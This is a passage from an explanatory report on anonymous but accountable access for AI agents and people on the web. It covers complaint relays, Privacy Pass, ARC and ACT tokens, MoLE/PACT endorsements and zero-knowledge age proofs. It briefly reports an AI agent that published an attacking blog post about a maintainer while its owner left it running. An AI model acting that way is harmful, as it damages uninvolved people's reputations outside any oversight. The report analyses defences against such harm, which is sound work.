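The registrar can send a code to the journalist's phone and ask her to type it in. It then signs the salted commitment to her number and the date. When the archive checks the signature, it learns that somebody with access to that number responded to the registrar on that date. But the archive has to trust the registrar, which could sign commitments to numbers that don't exist.

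Domain names already work somewhat like this, without the cryptography. People who register a domain have to supply contact details, which used to appear in a public directory called WHOIS. Privacy services put their own details there instead and forward messages to the owner. Since European data protection law tightened in 2018, registrars have hidden many owners' details by default, but they still have to offer an email address or web form for contacting the owner. Registrars also have to check that a new customer's email address or phone number works.

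Copying the domain rules in full would be risky, though. Some privacy services register a domain in their own name and let the customer use it. Under the standard contract, such a service accepts liability for harm done through the domain unless it names the customer within seven days to anyone who presents reasonable evidence of actionable harm. This helps fraud victims, but it gives the service a financial reason to hand over names quickly, and the journalist's old government could easily produce the evidence needed to get the journalist's name.

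How much the registrar can reveal depends on what kind of contact it stores. Many countries require phone companies to record the identity of everyone who buys a SIM card, so if the registrar has the journalist's number, a request to her phone company could link it to her name. An email account opened through Tor would reveal much less. She could also use a mailbox on the registrar's own server and collect her messages through Tor, leaving the registrar with no outside contact details to hash, leak or hand over.

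The mailbox is the safest option for her, but it's the least useful to a site trying to prevent Sybil attacks, because one person can open thousands of mailboxes for free, whereas each phone number costs money. A court would also get less information from a mailbox if her agent harmed someone.

Whichever contact she uses, sites can track her if she shows them all the same signed commitment. She should keep it private and prove in zero knowledge that she has one, signed by this registrar and dated within the last 90 days. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's signatures allow such proofs. The archive then learns which registrar she uses and that her contact worked recently. She should choose a registrar with many different customers, since one that served only exiled reporters would reveal her profession.

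### Passing on a complaint

The proof reveals so little that the archive does not know where to send a complaint. The journalist's agent therefore also gives the archive a label, which is her customer number at the registrar, encrypted with the registrar's public key. The label changes on each visit, like the sealed identity number in the escrow scheme, but here the registrar decrypts it only to forward a message.

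If the agent overloads the archive's server, the archive sends the registrar a complaint and the label. The registrar decrypts the label to get the journalist's contact details and forwards the complaint to her. She can fix the agent and reply by the same route. Nobody has opened the commitment, and the archive still doesn't know how to reach her directly.

The registrar learns from the complaint that her agent visited the archive. She could prevent this by leaving a one-time encryption key with the archive, which could then encrypt both the complaint and its own name before the registrar forwards them. But the registrar then couldn't filter out threats or links to spyware.

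A hostile government might well send such links. It could set up a website that her agent was likely to visit, collect the agent's label, and send a "complaint" with a link that installs spyware on her phone. It could also send a complaint at a chosen moment and ask the phone company which phones had just received a text from the registrar. After a few rounds, only one phone might match every time. The registrar could make these attacks harder by accepting only a few complaints per label, stripping out links and attachments, and delaying each message by a random number of hours.

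The registrar also shouldn't tell the sender exactly when a message arrived. Gegenhuber and colleagues describe earlier research in which delivery receipts from messaging apps revealed when someone's device was on, which was enough to profile their daily activity.

Shambaugh's case shows a gap in this scheme. The agent that attacked him had dealt with GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, so GitHub would have received the label and he wouldn't have. Sites would need to accept complaints from third parties and forward them. But GitHub already asks people for an email address when they open an account, so it could have forwarded his message without this cryptography.

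The journalist could also simply give the archive a forwarding email address. Some email providers let customers create a different one for every site, and the archive could test hers by writing to it. That would be good enough for many agents. A registrar's proof is more useful when an agent visits hundreds of sites without opening accounts, and each site has to decide immediately whether to let it in. The proof also gives the archive confirmation from a company that it may be able to hold responsible if the confirmation is false.

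### When the owner doesn't answer

A contact proof shows that somebody was reachable on one date. The journalist might lose her phone the next day. The registrar could test the contact every month, but each test would send another message that her phone company could see.

It also doesn't establish that the person who typed the code is responsible for the agent. A straw owner can type a code for a fee, just as one can scan a face. And a real owner may ignore complaints. The person behind MJ Rathbun hadn't reviewed the post about Shambaugh before it went up, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, but left the agent running for another six days. A relay could have delivered Shambaugh's complaint on the first day, but it couldn't have made the owner act.

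Even a large company with a formal channel for complaints can be slow to answer. Gegenhuber and colleagues first reported the weak limits to Meta, which owns WhatsApp, in September 2024. Meta marked a second report as a duplicate and at first closed a third as "not applicable". It agreed to a call almost a year after the first report, five days before the researchers planned to publish. The researchers had provided an abuse address for their server in case WhatsApp objected to the billions of queries, but nobody wrote to it.

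A registrar could refuse to renew the credential of any owner who ignores a serious complaint for, say, two weeks. The owner's agents would then lose access to every site that requires a current proof, so the registrar could penalize owners without needing their names. But someone at the registrar would have to decide which complaints are serious. Otherwise, the journalist's enemies could shut down her agent by sending false complaints while she was ill or in hiding.

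Some victims will want more than a forwarded complaint, which won't get them damages. Shambaugh argues that journalism, law and much else depend on tracing every action to an individual, and Hadfield and colleagues warn that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse. But a forwarded message could include legal papers, since some courts already let claimants serve unknown defendants by email. A victim could then start a case before knowing whom to sue, and the owner would find out about it, which the Chinese registry's design doesn't guarantee.

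## Anonymous tokens that let agents use websites

A forwarded complaint reaches an agent's owner only after the agent has caused trouble. Many sites block agents simply to prevent too many requests. The archive that asked the exiled journalist for her passport may only have feared that her agent would overload its server. Instead of asking for a passport, it could use anonymous tokens, which let a site limit how much each visitor does without learning who they are.

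### Why sites block agents and VPN users alike

A website that wants to limit each visitor's requests has to tell its visitors apart. Most sites identify them by IP address and a "fingerprint" of details such as browser version and screen size. If one address sends ten times as many requests as the others, the site may block it.

Blocking an address works badly when many people share it. A VPN sends many customers' traffic through the same few addresses, so one customer who attacks a site can get all the others blocked. AI agents have the same problem, as Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains. (Cloudflare filters attacks out of the traffic to a large share of the world's websites.) Most agents run in a few companies' data centres on the same software, so a site can't easily tell an honest one from a malicious one. Agents also send requests faster than people do. Someone ordering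 a pizza might make five requests, ten seconds apart, while an agent could send all five in one second.

Sites used to tell people from bots with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that were easy for people and hard for software. According to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, bots now solve them faster and more reliably than people do. Many sites therefore ask for an email address or a login, or tell visitors to turn off their VPNs. Hiding her location makes the journalist look more like a bot to these sites.

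Bots mostly do harm by operating at scale, so Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that a site only needs to know whether a visitor is within a reasonable limit. To resist Sybil attacks, the limit has to depend on something scarce. Email addresses, phone numbers and paid subscriptions all work to some degree, because each takes money or effort to get, and the site doesn't need the holder's name.

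Some operators want sites to recognise their bots. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, an operator publishes a public key and signs every request its bots send. OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare already sign requests from their platforms, according to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). This suits a search engine, which gains reliable access and has little privacy to lose, but it helps the journalist less. If her agent runs on OpenAI's platform, the signature shows only that the request came from OpenAI, so the archive still has to admit or block all of OpenAI's customers together. If she signs with her own key, every site she visits receives the same key, which can be used to link her visits. Cloudflare opposes extending the signatures to individual users for that reason.

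### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass dates from 2018, when its designers wanted to spare Tor users from solving Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs again and again. It gives Chaum's blind signature a new job. Cloudflare suggests that for agents, the AI platform could decide who gets tokens, since it already knows its customers and can allow each of them, say, 100 an hour. A token then works like this:

1. The agent picks a random 32-byte string, the token's nullifier, and blinds it.
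2. The platform confirms that the user has tokens left, and an issuer signs the blinded string.
3. The agent removes the blinding, which leaves an ordinary signature on the nullifier.
4. The agent shows a site the nullifier and the signature. The site checks the signature, makes sure it has never seen this nullifier before, and lets the request through.

With the small numbers from Chaum's scheme, the nullifier would be 5 and the signature 14. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it can't tell whose token the site received.

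Sites and services behind Cloudflare already handle billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mostly for relays that hide people's IP addresses. Apple uses the protocol to check that people are allowed to use its relay, without linking their browsing to their accounts. The search engine Kagi uses it for private searches. In each case, a few parties agreed in advance on who would issue tokens and who would accept them.

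Cloudflare identifies three gaps that matter for agents. The first is bandwidth. In the most widely used version, the agent and the issuer each send 256 bytes per token, so 1,000 tokens take half a megabyte.

Agents also can't safely reuse a token at a second site, because the two sites would see the same nullifier and know that one visitor had been to both. So the journalist needs separate tokens for each site, and the platform can cap her total requests but not her requests to the archive.

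The last gap is that the issuer can't revoke a single user's tokens. Suppose an attacker has 100 tokens and a site detects the attack on his third request. The site can refuse that request, but he has 97 tokens left and nobody can tell which they are. The issuer could change its key, but that would cancel everyone else's tokens as well.

### One credential for many requests

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) close the first two gaps by letting the agent make its own tokens from one credential, up to a fixed number. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies the scheme, which resembles the numbered slots that could limit how many agents one person registers.

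Suppose the archive allows three requests a day and the secret in the journalist's credential is 7. In a simplified version of the scheme, she adds 2 to her secret for her second request, which gives 9. She then finds 5, the number that gives 1 modulo 11 when multiplied by 9. She raises the archive's base, 18, to the power 5 and gets 3 modulo 23. Slots 1 and 3 give her 6 and 9 in the same way. In a group of proper size, the archive could not tell that these three numbers came from one visitor. She also proves in zero knowledge that each number comes from a secret the issuer has certified. For a fourth request she would have to reuse a slot, and the archive would notice the repeated number.

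The discussion forum uses a different base, 9, so the same three slots give 4, 8 and 18 there. One credential therefore works at both sites, and each site can enforce its own limit, but the sites can't match their records.

Checking an ARC credential requires the issuer's private key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at sites that Cloudflare protects. Versions that anyone can check are possible but less efficient. ARC also does not close the revocation gap, since an attacker can use the full allowance at every site.

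### A balance that the site can't read

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) make revocation possible by having the site replace the credential with every request. Suppose the journalist's credential contains a nullifier and a balance of 12 credits. When her agent makes a request, the archive takes a few credits and signs a new credential with a new nullifier and a smaller balance. It can take more credits if the request is suspicious. If it is sure the request is part of an attack, it doesn't issue a new one, which leaves the agent without a credential.

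But if the archive could see the user's balance, it could use it to identify her. It might set her balance to 873 and wait for a visitor with that balance. ACT therefore hides the balance and requires the agent to prove that it has enough credit.

If a request costs 3 credits, the agent must show that the remaining 9 isn't negative. It has to prove this because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 11, for example, −1 is the same as 10, so an agent that had overspent by one credit would appear to have 10 left. The agent writes 9 in binary, as 1001, and commits to each digit separately. It then proves in zero knowledge that every digit is 0 or 1, and that 8×1 + 4×0 + 2×0 + 1×1 equals the hidden remainder. This is called a range proof. A proof with ten binary digits only covers the numbers from 0 to 1,023. In a group of the size used in practice, −1 is a number about 78 decimal digits long, which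 is too large for that range, so an overspender can't produce the proof.

The archive can still change a balance it can't read, because the balance is an exponent. Multiplying 2⁹ by 2² gives 2¹¹, which refunds two credits. (A random factor, omitted here, stops the archive from working backwards to the 9.)

An agent with an ACT credential must receive a replacement before making another request, whereas an ARC credential allows many requests at once. Cloudflare suggests combining the two. A single-use ARC credential would admit an agent to each new site, and the site would then issue it an ACT balance. Cloudflare has also published a small working demonstration in which an agent gets three credits and spends them viewing a pizza menu.

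### What the new schemes cost

In October 2025 Cloudflare published timings for ARC, ACT and two older kinds of token, Blind RSA and VOPRF. Blind RSA is the most widely used version of Privacy Pass. VOPRF tokens replace the signature with the oblivious function that let the archive and the registrar compare phone numbers, which is faster because it uses elliptic curves. The table shows how long it takes to issue enough tokens for 1,000 requests and to handle each request. Cloudflare timed a single Blind RSA token, so the Blind RSA issuing times here are multiplied by 1,000.

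| | Blind RSA | VOPRF | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server time to issue | 2,690 ms | 99 ms | 1.35 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Data exchanged to issue | 512 KB | 64 KB | 0.7 KB | 0.3 KB |
| Agent's time per request | Not given | Not given | 0.74 ms | 2.25 ms |
| Server time per request | 0.04 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.74 ms | 1.79 ms |
| Data sent per request | 300 bytes | 96 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes, with 141 back |

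Issuing one ARC credential took the server about 70 times less work than issuing 1,000 VOPRF tokens, but each use took 13 times more. If an agent makes all 1,000 requests, the server spends about 0.16 seconds on VOPRF tokens, 0.74 on ARC and 1.8 on ACT. ARC saves the server time only if the agent makes fewer than about 140 of its 1,000 requests. ACT's messages are large because of the range proof, which gets longer as the maximum balance rises.

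Both schemes are fast enough for ordinary sites, since even ACT needs less than two milliseconds of server time per request. Their main advantage, much more than speed, is that they allow limits for each site and, with ACT, penalties for bad behaviour.

### Vetting a bot without naming it

A site still has to decide which agents should get a first credential. In an April draft, *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) proposed that an outside organisation vet the agents.

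1. The agent's operator registers with an attester, which might check that the operator is a registered company, owns a domain name or has paid $100. The attester signs an ordinary digital certificate.
2. When the agent reaches a new site, it proves in zero knowledge that it has a certificate from that attester. The proof includes a nullifier computed from the site's domain name and the current period, so the agent can't enrol there twice in one period.
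3. The site gives the agent an ARC credential, which it uses for its requests.

The second step uses Longfellow, a general-purpose proof system that is far slower than ARC, so the agent performs this step only once per site in each period.

The site learns that the visitor is someone this attester has vetted. Even a site that acts as its own attester can't connect a registration with later visits. A site can set different limits for different attesters' customers but can't single out one customer. Rescorla and Barnes intended this because they worry that sites able to identify particular bots will discriminate against them.

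How well this serves the journalist depends on what the attester checks. If attesters accept only companies, she would have to form one, and in many countries her name would then appear in a public register. She might prefer to pay the $100, though that is a lot of money for one reporter and very little for a business that sends spam.

### PACT: borrowing trust from another site

On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced a broader plan with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). It would let people use an account at one site as a reason for another site to trust them.

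An organisation that vouches for people is called an Anchor. It could be a VPN company, a newspaper with paying subscribers, or any site where someone has had an account for years. A Moderator sets the limits for a site, and is usually the site itself. If the journalist subscribes to a VPN, she could use PACT like this:

1. While she is logged in to the VPN company's site, the company gives her browser an endorsement, which is a token much like those in Privacy Pass.
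2. On her first visit to the archive, her browser spends the endorsement and receives a credential with a starting balance. The Moderator records the endorsement's nullifier so that nobody can spend it again.
3. On each visit her browser presents the credential. The Moderator learns only whether it passes a test, such as having enough credits, and returns an updated one.

PACT uses two objects because the VPN company and the archive have no reason to trust each other with a private key. The endorsement passes between them once, and afterwards the archive needs only its own key.

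Her agent can carry the same credential. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) explains that the site can't tell from the credential whether she or her agent is visiting. If the agent misbehaves, her balance falls, so she has a reason to supervise it. The company that runs an agent could instead act as an Anchor and endorse its own agents, and sites could then treat them differently from people.

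The Moderator doesn't learn which of its accepted Anchors endorsed a user. If it did, a user endorsed by an exile newspaper might reveal that she subscribes to it whenever she used the endorsement. The usual way to hide which Anchor endorsed her relies on the fact that anybody can fake a Schnorr transcript if they choose the challenge in advance.

Suppose the Moderator accepts two Anchors and she has an endorsement from one. She prepares a fake proof for the other, using a challenge she picked herself, such as 5. The Moderator then sends the challenge 3 and requires the challenges in her two proofs to add up to it modulo 11. Her genuine proof must use 9, because 5 + 9 is 14, which is 3 modulo 11, and her endorsement lets her answer that challenge honestly. The Moderator sees two valid proofs, with the challenges 5 and 9, and can't tell which challenge she picked. Somebody with no endorsement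 would have to fake both proofs in advance, and their challenges would add up to the Moderator's only by luck.

### Where the standards stand

In July, engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare turned the plan into three draft standards and renamed it MoLE, for "Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements". One draft covers the architecture. A second, *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), describes two kinds of endorsement and three kinds of credential, including ACT, though later versions may add or remove some. The third, *MoLE HTTP Transport* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), specifies how browsers and sites exchange MoLE messages.

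The IETF, which develops the internet's technical standards, has opened a mailing list for MoLE but has not adopted the drafts, which expire in January 2027. The partners gave no deployment date when they announced PACT, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*.

The ARC specification by Yun and colleagues expired in September 2026, and the IETF now lists it as dead. Rescorla and Barnes had already replaced ARC with ACT in their July revision, which also borrows MoLE's roles. ACT's higher overhead is therefore more relevant than ARC's to anyone who wants to deploy these designs.

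In the same revision, Rescorla and Barnes point out a possible mistake in MoLE. The nullifier in its Longfellow version doesn't seem to depend on which Moderator receives it. If so, the journalist's agent would show the same value to every Moderator in a given period, and the Moderators could link her visits by comparing records. Adding the Moderator's name to the nullifier calculation should fix this.

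MoLE is meant to protect privacy even if Anchors and Moderators collude, or if an attacker has a large quantum computer. Cloudflare's *The post-quantum future of web privacy* (November 2026) also discusses the quantum threat. A scheme could keep old visits private and still let someone with a large quantum computer work out the issuer's key and forge unlimited tokens.

### Who could still recognise the journalist

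The VPN company knows who she is and that it endorsed her, but not where she used the endorsement. A court could order the company to hand over its customer list, but the list doesn't show what anyone read. A thief who copied the Moderator's database would find the nullifiers already used, which don't identify anyone. If the thief stole the VPN company's signing key instead, he could endorse any number of bots until the company replaced the key.

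Her own phone may reveal more, because her browser has to keep track of which Anchor each endorsement came from. Someone who seized the phone might see that she had an account with the exile newspaper.

A hostile Moderator could also try to discover her Anchor by changing the list of Anchors it accepts. With 16 Anchors, it could offer her eight, see whether her browser can respond, and then keep halving the remaining candidates. Four rounds would be enough if it could recognise her between rounds, for example through a cookie. If the Moderator accepts only one Anchor, it already knows which one she uses. Rescorla and Barnes suggest systems that let users check that everybody is getting the same list and the same keys.

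None of this stops a site from setting cookies, and her agent still needs something like Tor to hide its network address.

### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare argues that a system for governing access to the internet can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a blocked visitor can come back as somebody new. A "log in with" button makes visitors accountable but lets another company see which sites they use. A system that is both anonymous and accountable probably needs somebody to make and enforce rules. Cloudflare says no widely deployed system offers both anonymity and accountability to the same people.

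The closest precedent is the certificate system browsers use to check a website's identity. Many companies issue certificates, and browser makers stop trusting issuers that break the rules, but no similar system exists for web users.

Cloudflare doesn't prove that the three properties conflict, and whether PACT has all of them depends on what "accountable" means. PACT comes fairly close if the word means that people who abuse a site lose something they can't easily replace, but it provides no accountability in the sense of letting a victim find somebody to sue.

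Even the weaker kind of accountability suffers as the system becomes more open. Suppose a Moderator allows 100 requests per endorsement and every Anchor gives each customer one endorsement a week. With one Anchor, a customer gets 100 requests a week. With 50 Anchors, someone with an account at every one gets 5,000, and the Moderator can't tell that the endorsements all belong to the same person. Cutting the allowance to two requests per endorsement would bring that person's total back to 100, but an honest reader with a single account would get only two.

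So PACT still faces the trade-off, but each site can choose its own balance. PACT also eases it by increasing a reader's allowance as they behave well, so a spammer has to put time into every account. Cloudflare considers decentralisation essential on the open web but admits it doesn't yet fully know how to build such a system.

### Weak Anchors

An Anchor might sell endorsements to spammers or fail to notice that one person has opened a thousand accounts. The Moderator would see more abuse but couldn't tell which Anchor it came from. The Moderator also can't give a larger starting balance to customers of a careful Anchor, since that would reveal which Anchor they used. Mozilla concedes that Moderators will in practice have to set everyone's starting balance to suit the weakest Anchor they accept.

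Mozilla's remedy is to score Anchors from encrypted reports that nobody can read individually. In a simple version, each report is 1 if a visitor from a given Anchor caused trouble and 0 if not. The sender splits it into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two servers. Working modulo 11, reports of 1, 0 and 1 might become 4 and 8, 9 and 2, and 6 and 6. The first server adds 4, 9 and 6 and gets 8. The second adds 8, 2 and 6 and gets 5. Their totals add up to 13, which is 2 modulo 11, so the servers learn that two visitors caused trouble but not which two.

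This works only if the two servers don't pool the individual numbers, so it adds another party to trust. It also reveals a lot if an Anchor has only a few users in the sample.

Until Moderators have good scores, they will be tempted to accept only large, familiar companies. The June announcement didn't help. CBINEWS's *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026) pointed out that it left unclear what a site must know about people before it can vouch for them. A few companies may also end up doing most of the moderating. Many sites already rely on Cloudflare to filter their traffic and could easily let it moderate for them. A reader's good record at one site would then help her at all the others, but a mistaken penalty would also count against her at all of them. Mozilla replies that each site can choose its Moderator and that websites can already share bans through a common account system.

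### When the device becomes the gate

Phone and computer manufacturers may be the strongest Anchors, because devices cost money and are hard to copy. Manufacturers install a secret key in many devices, and the device can use this key to sign a statement about what software it is running. This is called device attestation.

Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal, made in 2023 and abandoned the same year, would have let websites request such statements. A site would have learned a visitor's browser, operating system and device, and could have turned away any that it hadn't approved. Anyone launching a new browser would then have had to persuade sites to accept it.

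Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, are much more private. They use Privacy Pass, so a site learns that a visitor has an approved Apple device but can't link her visits. According to Mozilla, this privacy depends on Apple and a separate token issuer not colluding. The tokens still exclude people without an approved device, and that could include a journalist who has replaced her phone's operating system with one that resists spyware.

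PACT's designers don't want to require attestation. But if people start selling endorsements, Moderators will look for Anchors whose endorsements are harder to farm, and device makers can offer those. Cloudflare says anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser, run any operating system and still get access to the web. If attestation from certain manufacturers becomes the only signal that works, it says, "we should stop". This is a good test, but nobody is responsible for enforcing it, and each site could gradually come to rely on those manufacturers' attestation alone.

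The same methods can prove other facts about a visitor. Cloudflare warns that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." A site that now requires proof of a solved CAPTCHA could later require proof that a visitor has a Google account, lives in a certain country or is over 18. Each requirement may seem reasonable, and because the proof is anonymous, the site's operator can say that it doesn't reduce visitors' privacy. But people who lack the property lose access, and each added requirement shrinks the anonymity set of those who remain.

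Cloudflare wants to go ahead anyway, because sites are already restricting access and the alternatives are fingerprinting and logins. People can at least see an explicit request for a proof, and their browsers can refuse excessive ones. This is a fair argument against the present system, but it would be stronger if the draft standards limited what a site may demand.

### Harm that stays under the limit

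A rate limit doesn't stop an agent that causes harm with a single request. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh needed only one blog post, and a fraudster needs only one advertisement for a flat that doesn't exist.

Rescorla and Barnes say that their system can't support a list of banned bots or an audit of what one bot has done. Some attacks also become harder to notice. In credential stuffing, for example, an attacker tries stolen passwords on many accounts. If the site can't link the attempts, 500 of them look like 500 visitors who each mistyped a password, although the site can still compare IP addresses.

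In ACT, a Moderator can punish an agent only while handling that agent's request. If a victim reports a fraud the next day, the agent already has its updated credential, and the Moderator can't tell which credential that is. Tsang and colleagues' blacklistable credentials can ban someone afterwards, but they become slow when the blacklist is long.

Sites can deal with much of this by requiring stronger assurances when more is at stake, as Hadfield and colleagues propose for their registry. An anonymous token could be enough to read the archive, but a marketplace could require a deposit, an insured owner or an escrowed identity before an agent advertises a flat, so that fraud victims have some redress.

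### Readers without an endorsement

The exiled journalist can probably get an endorsement, because she lives in a country where she can buy a VPN subscription. A student in the country she fled may not be able to get an endorsement. Suppose he reads foreign news through Tor. His bank card may not work abroad. Visa and Mastercard cards from Russian banks, for example, have not worked abroad since 2022. His phone number is registered in his name, and he has no old accounts with foreign companies.

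Mozilla intends for someone like him to be no worse off than now. A site could still offer him a CAPTCHA or an account, and give him a credential if he succeeds. With that credential, he might need to solve only one CAPTCHA instead of 20, and could then build up a good record. But if bots are better than people at CAPTCHAs, a sensible site will give the credential a very small balance.

The fallback may also get worse once most visitors have endorsements, because a site then loses fewer customers by blocking the rest. As a partial defence, Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that browsers sometimes ignore a request for a credential at random, even when they have one. If they did this one time in 20, a site that blocked everyone without a credential would also turn away 5% of visits from people it wanted. The rule applies only where the credential is optional, so it can't help people without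 a credential at a site that requires one.

He may have a real-name account with a large platform in his country, which could act as an Anchor. The platform couldn't see that he used its endorsement at the archive, and an archive that accepted many Anchors wouldn't learn where he came from. But the government could order the platform to refuse endorsements to its critics, or to endorse a million government bots. Foreign Moderators would then have good reason to reject the Anchor, which would block its honest customers along with the bots.

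A charity that provides free VPN access could endorse him instead. It would have to limit its endorsements, perhaps by requiring invitations or capping how many it issues each day, and some would still reach spammers. Any Moderator that accepted the charity's endorsements might therefore have to lower everyone's starting balance. An archive that wants readers in censored countries might accept that, but a shop that doesn't deliver there has no reason to.

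## Zero-knowledge proofs from government identity documents

The student who can't get an endorsement may still have a passport or identity card, which is hard to obtain in bulk. A government has checked who he is and signed the result. If he could prove facts from the signed document without showing it, he wouldn't need a VPN company or a newspaper to vouch for him.

Governments also want such proofs because many now require websites to check visitors' ages, and a site that collects identity cards to do this can leak them, as Discord's contractor may have. Google and Microsoft have each built a system that lets people use a digital driving licence to prove they are over 18 without sending the licence to anyone.

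### What the phone proves

A digital driving licence is a file signed by a government. The usual format, mdoc, contains a salted hash of each attribute, an expiry date and a public key. The matching private key stays in the phone's secure element, a chip designed so that nobody can copy keys out of it.

Suppose the exiled journalist now lives in a country that issues these licences, and a site wants to know that she is an adult. The site sends her phone a fresh random number, and the secure element signs it. The phone then proves in zero knowledge that it has a file that meets four conditions:

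1. The government's signature on the file is valid.
2. One of the hashes in the file comes from a salt and a date of birth at least 18 years ago.
3. The file has not expired.
4. The public key in the file matches the signature on the random number.

The site sees the government's public key, today's date and the random number it sent, but not the file, her date of birth or either signature. Without the fourth condition, an adult could post the file online, and every child who downloaded it could pass as that adult.

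*Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) introduced Google's system, now called Longfellow. In the paper's test, the government had already put an "over 18" entry in the file, and the phone proved that the entry was true. *Vega* (Kaviani and Setty, 2026) describes Microsoft's system, which calculates the age from the hidden date of birth, so the same licence also works for sites with an age limit of 16 or 21.

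### Why a proof is better than crossing out the name

The phone could instead send the signed file and reveal only the "over 18" entry, keeping the values behind the other hashes hidden. The early EU wallet design used this method, called selective disclosure. But the signature, the device key and the exact expiry time are the same on every visit, so any of them can link her visits.

BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, solve this by letting the holder disguise the signature before each use. In a simplified version with the toy numbers from earlier, the journalist's attributes combine into the number 9 and the issuer's private key is 5. Her signature is 2, because 2⁵ equals 9 modulo 23. Before a visit she picks a random exponent, say 4, and raises both numbers to it, which turns the 9 into 6 and the 2 into 16. The same relationship holds between the new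 numbers, because 16⁵ equals 6 modulo 23. The site can check this without knowing the private key, using an operation called a pairing, and she proves in zero knowledge that the 6 is a disguised version of her attributes. On her next visit she picks another exponent, and the site receives two new numbers.

BBS proofs are fast, but governments can't easily adopt them. According to Frigo and shelat, many issuers' signing hardware supports only the older RSA and ECDSA signatures. The secure elements in people's phones have the same limitation, so they can't tie a BBS credential to one phone. ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, adds that standards bodies such as the US agency NIST haven't approved the newer algorithms, and that replacing every licence and passport would take years.

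### How Longfellow checks a licence it can't see

Longfellow works with the signatures that governments already use. It turns the ordinary checks on a licence into a circuit, a very long list of additions and multiplications. The phone then proves that it did them all correctly.

The main tool is sumcheck, which lets the site check the phone's claim about a huge sum without adding it up. In a small example, the formula is a + 2b + 3ab, where a and b can each be 0 or 1. The four possible results are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the phone claims a total of 9. All arithmetic is modulo 11.

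1. The phone adds the results for b = 0 and b = 1 but leaves a open, and sends the line 5a + 2. The site checks that the line's values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9.
2. The site picks a random value for a, say 2. The line's value there is 12, which is 1 modulo 11.
3. The phone puts a = 2 into the formula and sends the result, 8b + 2. Its values at b = 0 and b = 1 are 2 and 10, which again add up to 12, or 1.
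4. The site picks a random b, say 5, where this line gives 42, or 9. The site puts a = 2 and b = 5 into the original formula and also gets 9, so it accepts.

If the phone had claimed a total of 10, it would have had to send a false line in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so checking a random point almost always exposes the lie when the numbers are as large as those in real systems. The exchange also saves much more work at the sizes used in practice: with 20 variables, the sum has about a million terms, but the exchange takes only 20 rounds.

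The lines would reveal information about the licence, so Longfellow hides them in commitments. It then uses a second proof system, Ligero, to show that the hidden lines would have passed the site's checks. As with Schnorr's proof, the phone can generate the random choices by hashing, so it sends everything in one message.

Hashing a licence means manipulating single bits, while checking its signature means multiplying very large numbers. Longfellow uses a different kind of arithmetic for each, which is much faster than using one kind for both. It adds a random checksum to stop the phone from hashing one licence and using the signature from another.

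### Vega's shortcuts

Hashing the licence is the slowest part of producing the proof. The hash function processes 64 bytes at a time, so a typical licence of about two kilobytes needs 30 rounds of the same calculation. Vega combines the 30 rounds into one by adding them together with random weights, a method called folding. Someone who faked some of the rounds would need the errors to cancel out, which they can't arrange without knowing the weights in advance.

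Vega also prepares part of the proof only once per licence. The government's signature doesn't change between visits, so the phone prepares the proof of that signature in advance and disguises it differently for each site.

| Test | Time to make proof | Time to check it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longfellow, Pixel 6 Pro phone | 1,170 ms | 680 ms | Not given |
| Longfellow, cloud server, one thread | 501 ms | 244 ms | 325 kB |
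| Vega, same server, one thread | 237 ms | 57 ms | 108 kB |
| Vega, same server, 16 threads | 92 ms | 23 ms | 108 kB |

The phone figures come from Frigo and shelat and the rest from Kaviani and Setty. Kaviani and Setty measured the 92 milliseconds on a rented server with 16 virtual processors, using a simulated secure element, although Microsoft's *Vega*, an announcement for a general audience, describes the hardware as "a commodity client device". The one-thread figure is a fairer comparison with Longfellow, which uses only one thread. Vega also needed 390 milliseconds of preparation on one thread and up to 562 megabytes of memory, which could be a problem on a cheap phone.

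Either system is probably fast enough. Even the slowest result in the table is about a second on a 2021 phone, whereas a 2016 system needed at least a minute to prove possession of a comparable certificate. *libZK* (Geoghegan, Frigo and shelat, 2025) reports that Longfellow has sped up by more than 20% since its first tests, and that two outside security reviews found no problems in the proof scheme. ISRG was writing a second version of the software to test the specification, and had already filed 42 issues.

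### Can an agent use the proof?

Microsoft suggests that an agent could prove its principal is over 18, or is a licensed doctor, without holding the licence. The principal's phone would make the proof and the agent would pass it on.

This protects the licence if somebody hijacks the agent, but the phone has to sign a new random number for each session. If the journalist's agent visits 200 sites overnight, her phone has to sign 200 times. The EU's app also requires a PIN, fingerprint or face scan before every proof, so an agent can't use it while she sleeps. Cryptographers have designed credentials that a holder can pass on in a restricted form, but neither Longfellow nor Vega offers this. It might be more practical for her to prove her age once at each site and receive an anonymous token that her agent could use from then on.

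A proof of age also doesn't stop a Sybil attack, because one adult can make any number of proofs. A site that wants to count people would need a nullifier that stays the same when someone renews a document.

### Batches, and what the issuer can still find out

Issuers can make selective disclosure harder to track by giving each person many copies of a credential. The European Commission's *Threat Model* for its age-checking app recommends that an issuer supply 30 proofs of age at a time, each with its own signature and valid for up to three months. The app deletes each one after use, so two sites can't match the signatures they receive.

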